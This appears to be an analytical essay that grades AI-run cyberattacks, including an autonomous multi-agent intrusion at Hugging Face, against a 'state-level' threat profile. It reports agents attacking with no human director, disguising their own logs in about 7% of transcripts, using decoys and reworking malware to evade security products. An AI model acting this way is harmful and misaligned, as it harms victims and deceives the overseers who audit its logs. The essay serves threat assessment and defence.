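The victim's account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), is less dramatic. It reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the company's public models. SecurityBrief UK reports that an AI-assisted monitoring system flagged the intrusion, and that the company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and separate the real damage from decoy activity.

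The attack should be rated by what it achieved, which was limited access to one company for a few days, rather than by its 700 agents. RAND's definitions give 100 people for an OC4 operation and 1,000 for an OC5 operation, but those figures describe people with different skills. Many of the agents were copies of the same few models, and the output of one coordinating agent included a complaint about "too many duplicate efforts".

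METR acknowledges weaknesses in its investigation. It relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and these agents were often unreliable. Some of the attackers' activity was missing from the data, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. Some of the records were also false. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent under investigation had disguised what it was doing in at least a few places. Investigators who use an AI's own logs to work out what it did should therefore compare them with the victim's records.

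It is unusually easy to say what would have happened without AI in the Hugging Face incident. There was no human attacker for the agents to help, so without them nobody would have attacked Hugging Face that week. The incident therefore shows what AI systems can do alone more clearly than any of the campaigns that people directed.

### Filling in the profiles

In a real attack, "not tested" also has to cover things that may have happened but that nobody reported.

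| Line | November 2025 campaign | Russia-linked campaign | Lone hacktivist | ARTEX attacks | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen defended target | Partly shown | Partly shown | Not tested | Partly shown | Partly shown |
| Sustained access | Not tested | Partly shown | Partly shown | Not tested | Not tested |
| Concealment | Not tested | Partly shown | Partly shown | Not tested | Partly shown |
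| Custom tools | Partly shown | Shown | Partly shown | Not tested | Shown |
| Response to discovery | Not tested | Partly shown | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Who worked with the AI | A state group | Skilled state-linked operators | One person | Criminals and state-linked groups | Nobody |

The Russia-linked campaign has the strongest profile, and it is also the one in which experienced spies supplied much of the judgement. It gets "shown" for custom tools because the agents, by themselves, adapted malicious software until real security products stopped recognising it. It gets only "partly shown" for its response to discovery because Anthropic describes agents reacting to security products, not to a team trying to remove them. A stricter grader could mark that line "not tested".

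ARTEX should not be graded "failed" on concealment, because that grade requires a serious attempt to hide, and the known operators mostly don't seem to have made one. The tool makes no attempt to hide by default, and its victims often noticed the attacks. Operators could change the addresses their traffic came from, which gets past simple filters, but they otherwise left the tool as easy to detect as it was by default. The grade for a target chosen in advance depends mainly on an attack on three named South Korean banks that exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. The attacker also used Claude Code, so the result can't be credited entirely to ARTEX.

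The Hugging Face agents are rated "partly shown" on concealment because they used decoys and disguised records, although the company still caught them within days. Their response to discovery is rated "not tested" because the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR doesn't know why so many runs ended at once, and there is no sign that defenders drove the agents out.

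Only the hacktivist's profile is relevant to the claim about lone operators. Two of its five lines are untested and none is "shown", so it is a weak basis for calling a campaign state-level.

### Whether speed can replace stealth

Some people would object that these profiles mark AI down for lacking stealth, which it may not need. State spies learned to hide because human hackers work slowly, and a slow intruder who sets off alarms gets caught. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC said tools like ARTEX "trade stealth for speed". Setting off alarms may not matter if an intruder can take the data before anybody reacts.

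A simple calculation supports this. Suppose that after a noisy intruder sets off an alarm, defenders have a 12% chance of blocking it each hour. An intrusion that takes three hours then has a 68% chance of escaping a block (0.88³), while one that takes three days has about a 0.01% chance (0.88⁷²). Cutting the time from three days to three hours therefore helps the intruder as much as a large improvement in concealment would.

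Many attempts can also make up for a low success rate, even when the attacker wants something specific. Vapor Panda, the Chinese espionage group, got into about 4.5% of the organisations it attacked with ARTEX, based on the nine breaches that CrowdStrike confirmed. At that rate, an attack on the ship-engine company alone would very probably fail. But suppose that 20 suppliers, test laboratories and business partners hold copies of parts of the designs. If the chance of getting into each is 4.5% and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting into at least one is about 60%. The FBI warns that ARTEX can already map such relationships and use a weaker supplier to reach a stronger company. This is probably the best argument that criteria based on a single chosen target miss part of the danger.

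The opposing view is that fast, noisy attacks are a different kind of threat and need a different name. If an intruder takes the engine designs in three hours but sets off every alarm, the company knows what it lost and can warn its customers, change its plans and close the way in before next year's designs exist. Speed does not help with what Volt Typhoon was doing, because an intruder that wants to switch off a water plant in a future war has to stay unnoticed until the war starts.

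The label also affects how people respond to the threat. A company that hears it faces "state-level" attackers may conclude that ordinary precautions are useless, or spend its money on specialists who hunt for hidden intruders. The FBI's advice on ARTEX is to take ordinary precautions: secure internet-facing applications, restrict access to cloud administration, and review logins and app permissions. These measures would also hinder a patient spy, but they wouldn't be enough to stop one.

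The second view is right about the label, though the first is right that these attacks can do a state's work in some cases. The profile already requires an intruder to keep its access only for as long as the mission needs, so a spy who wants only one drone maker's software can succeed in an afternoon. The profile doesn't record how quickly an attack reaches its goal or how many targets one operator can handle at once. Anyone assessing the danger should report those two figures beside the profile, since they determine how many victims there will be and how long defenders have to respond, but shouldn't use them to raise a grade for concealment.

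Both sides also tend to assume that AI attacks are noisy, but the public record may exaggerate how many are. Suppose 80 of 100 AI-run intrusions are noisy, and defenders catch 90% of the noisy ones but only 10% of the quiet ones. They will catch 72 noisy intrusions and two quiet ones, so 97% of the known cases will be noisy. Of the 26 they miss, 18 will be quiet.

The trade-off between speed and stealth may not last. The NCSC warned that later tools could have stealth built in, and researchers have already counted more than 130 variants of ARTEX. The Russia-linked group used AI for both, rebuilding its software to avoid detection while automating most of the campaign.
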